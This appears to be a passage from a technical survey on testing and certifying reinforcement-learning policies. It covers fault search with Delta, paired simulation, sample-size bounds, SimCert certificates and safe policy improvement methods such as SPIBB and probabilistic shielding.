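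He and colleagues tested Delta on pole balancing (CartPole), the car in the valley (MountainCar), a two-part pendulum that must swing upwards (Acrobot), and simulated robots with one leg (Hopper) or two (Walker2D). The figures are averages over five repetitions, and "regions" are cells of a grid over the starting states.

| Task | Failures found in step 1 | Faults found in step 3 | Regions with such faults | Agent's mean reward | Challenger's mean reward |
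|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 105.6 | 81.0 | 495.7 | 496.0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | −129.8 | −128.2 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | −81.3 | −84.2 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 |

With the same challengers, Delta found on average 50.2% more faults than the best of three existing search tools.

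The number of faults is a poor measure of how serious they are, because any lead in reward by the challenger, however small, counts as a fault. Each step in MountainCar subtracts one point, so a challenger that reaches the goal one step sooner reveals a "fault". The 3,752 MountainCar faults also came from only three or four patterns of behaviour.

The counts also don't show which policy is better. Delta doesn't count the starting states from which the original agent does better, and in Acrobot it found 5,450 faults even though the challenger's average reward was slightly lower than the agent's.

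He and colleagues repaired each agent by training it further on the runs that its challengers had won, and the mean reward rose in all five tasks. The repaired agents failed 74% to 100% less often from the starting states that had caused failures in step 1. In MountainCar these failures disappeared, but a new CureFuzz search still found 37.4 failures on average. Passing the old tests is therefore weaker evidence that a repair worked than a new search that finds no failures.

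For random environments, Delta runs both policies five times from each starting state and reports a fault if a one-sided Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level favours the challenger. In a version of Hopper with random wind, it reported 87.8 faults, compared with 32.4 for the next-best tool. But with five runs per policy, the test flags about 48 of every 1,000 starting states where there is no difference between the policies. The number of false alarms among the 87.8 depends on how many states Delta tried. Rerunning the flagged states with new random numbers would expose most of the false alarms.

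### Paired simulation

To estimate how much two policies differ on average, a tester can simulate each many times. Using the same random numbers for both policies usually reduces the number of runs needed. Let X be 1 if the first policy crashes and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the second. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y).

If the runs are independent, the covariance is 0. Policies A and D, which crash with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05, then give a variance of 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. If both runs instead share one random number u, as in the earlier product of A and D, then D crashes only when A does. The difference is 1 in 5% of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.0475. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so pairing reduces that number by almost two thirds.

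Sharing random numbers reduces the number of test runs needed much more when the two policies are nearly alike. Suppose the old policy crashes with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.099. Suppose also that, when paired runs share random numbers, the outcomes differ only in the 0.1% of pairs where the old policy alone crashes. To estimate the 0.001 difference in crash probability with a standard error of 0.0005, a tester needs about 717,000 independent pairs but only about 4,000 pairs with shared random numbers.

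Each random number has to play the same role in both runs. If wind and sensor noise come from a single sequence and one policy takes an extra sensor reading, every later gust will differ between the runs. Simulators can avoid this by using a separate sequence for each source of randomness. A bad match can even increase the variance. If A crashed when u < 0.1 and D when u > 0.95, they would never crash together, and the variance would rise to 0.1475.

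### What a clean record proves

If two policies disagree in a fraction p of all runs, the probability that n independent runs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To detect a disagreement with probability c, a tester therefore needs

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

runs. Tappler and colleagues use this formula to decide how often their search should repeat an action in order to see all its possible outcomes. For c = 0.95 and p = 0.001, it gives 2,995 runs. After 3,000 runs without a disagreement, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policies disagree in at most about 0.1% of runs. A handy approximation for the bound is 3/n, so a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 runs. A single disagreement in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

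The runs must be independent draws from one distribution of starting states. Three thousand steps of one long run don't qualify, and neither do starting states picked by a search like Delta's. The bound holds only for that distribution. For example, policies A and B would pass any number of tests from S but disagree in every test from M.

### Certificates for most inputs

A tool can also bound how often two networks differ without running them on samples. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a network with its compressed version using a relaxed form of epsilon-equivalence. The outputs must differ by at most epsilon on at least a fraction γ of the input region, measured by volume. Equivalently, an input drawn uniformly at random from the region must give a difference of at most epsilon with probability at least γ.

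SimCert first analyzes both networks together layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does, and bounds their difference above and below by linear functions of the input. It then bounds the probability that these functions stay between −epsilon and epsilon. PROVEN, an earlier tool for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality for this step, which depends only on the inputs' ranges. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account and often gives a better bound when the variance is small.

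In an example from the paper, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and epsilon is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within epsilon with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's inequality guarantees at least 0.236. Both bounds are very loose. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56, so the difference is within epsilon for at least about 78% of inputs.

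On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Bernstein's inequality gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding's, especially when epsilon was small. Li and colleagues also pruned a network that classifies photographs and calculated how far 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary before the guarantee failed.

| Share pruned | Epsilon | Proof for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs, Hoeffding | 99.99% of inputs, SimCert |
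|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01% of the inputs therefore extends the permitted variation by 9% to 20%. That may not be worthwhile for a policy, because a closed loop doesn't visit all states equally often. The excluded inputs could be the states just before a collision, and a policy that steers towards them would reach them far more often than once in 10,000 steps. SimCert covers only single decisions.

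### Safe policy improvement from logged data

In medicine, for example, it may be unacceptable to try out a new policy before knowing that it is good enough. Safe policy improvement compares the policies using only records of the old one. The goal is

Pr[V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's expected total reward, ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the permitted chance of error. The probability refers to the records, which might by chance be misleading.

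One approach estimates the improvement by reweighting the records. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.8, each record of that action counts four times. The tester then computes a lower confidence bound on V(new) − V(old) and accepts the new policy only if the bound is above 0. This test must use records that were not used to produce the new policy. The weights multiply over a run, so ten such actions in a row give a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a few long runs can dominate the estimate.

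*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound for yes-or-no decisions and falls back on the old policy in cases the data can't settle. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its error rate stayed at or below 5%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models that draft N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The method chooses an N above 1 only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover any particular sample size.

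The other approach restricts how the new policy may differ from the old one. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, describe a widely used method of this kind called SPIBB, which counts how often each action was recorded in each state. In each state, actions with fewer than N records keep their old probability, and the remaining probability goes to the action that looks best among those with at least N records.

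For example, suppose the old policy chose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third action has too few records. The new policy keeps the third action at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the better of the other two.

A sufficient value for N is

N = 32 · V_max² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) · ln(8 · |S|² · |A|² / δ),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, γ is now the discount factor for later rewards, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (The paper prints ζ without the square, but its own figures fit the square. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced the permitted loss from 41.36 to 19.09, close to a factor of √5.)

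For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of a tenth of V_max, the formula requires about 18 million records of each action in each state. Experiments use far smaller thresholds. With N = 200, the formula permits a loss of about 30 · V_max, but two policies can differ by at most 2 · V_max, so the guarantee is empty. In that case, the evidence for the method comes from its performance in experiments.

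Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by pooling records from different states. If the chance of slipping is known to be the same everywhere on a frozen lake, ten records from each of 100 cells give 1,000 records for estimating it. In two of their five environments, pooling achieved the same results with less than a hundredth of the data. But with pooling, a misleading estimate affects many states at once, and in three environments the worst result in 1,024 repetitions was further below the old policy's performance than with ordinary SPIBB.

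A policy that is at least as good as the old one can still be unsafe, since the old policy may be dangerous and a policy can earn a high reward while taking risks. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a shield computed from the same records. They estimate a range for each transition probability and forbid actions whose worst-case risk is above a limit, even if the old policy used them. Their method requires the unsafe states, the target states and a list of possible transitions as input.

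Galesloot and colleagues repeated their experiments 1,000 times on each of four benchmarks. The shield helped most when there was little data. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the average of all unshielded results, whatever the amount of data. However, the new policy's performance is guaranteed only relative to the shielded version of the old policy, so if the shield blocks a risky but high-reward action, the new policy may get less reward than the unshielded old policy.

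Most methods with such guarantees need a finite set of states. *Deep SPI* (2025) works with learned models of the environment, but its probabilistic guarantees still require a finite internal representation.

### How the guarantees differ

| Result | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs | No violation in the stated set | Violations outside the set, or where the model is wrong |
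| SimCert certificate | A small difference on a stated share of the inputs | Large differences on the rest, which the policy may visit often |
| 3,000 runs without a disagreement | With 95% confidence, a disagreement rate of at most about 0.1% | Rarer disagreements, and common ones from other starting states |
| Safe policy improvement | With probability 1 − δ, an expected reward at most ζ lower | Rare disasters that hardly change the average |
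| Search that finds no fault | No fault in the cases tried | Any rate of faults elsewhere |

Suppose a new policy has a fault that causes a crash in one run in a million. A sound verifier can't certify the policy as crash-free if its model includes the fault. Three thousand random runs would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. If a crash lowers the reward by 1,000 points, the fault lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, so safe policy improvement could easily accept the policy. A search like Delta's might find the fault within minutes because it targets failures instead of sampling at random. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing gives no estimate of how often the policy fails.
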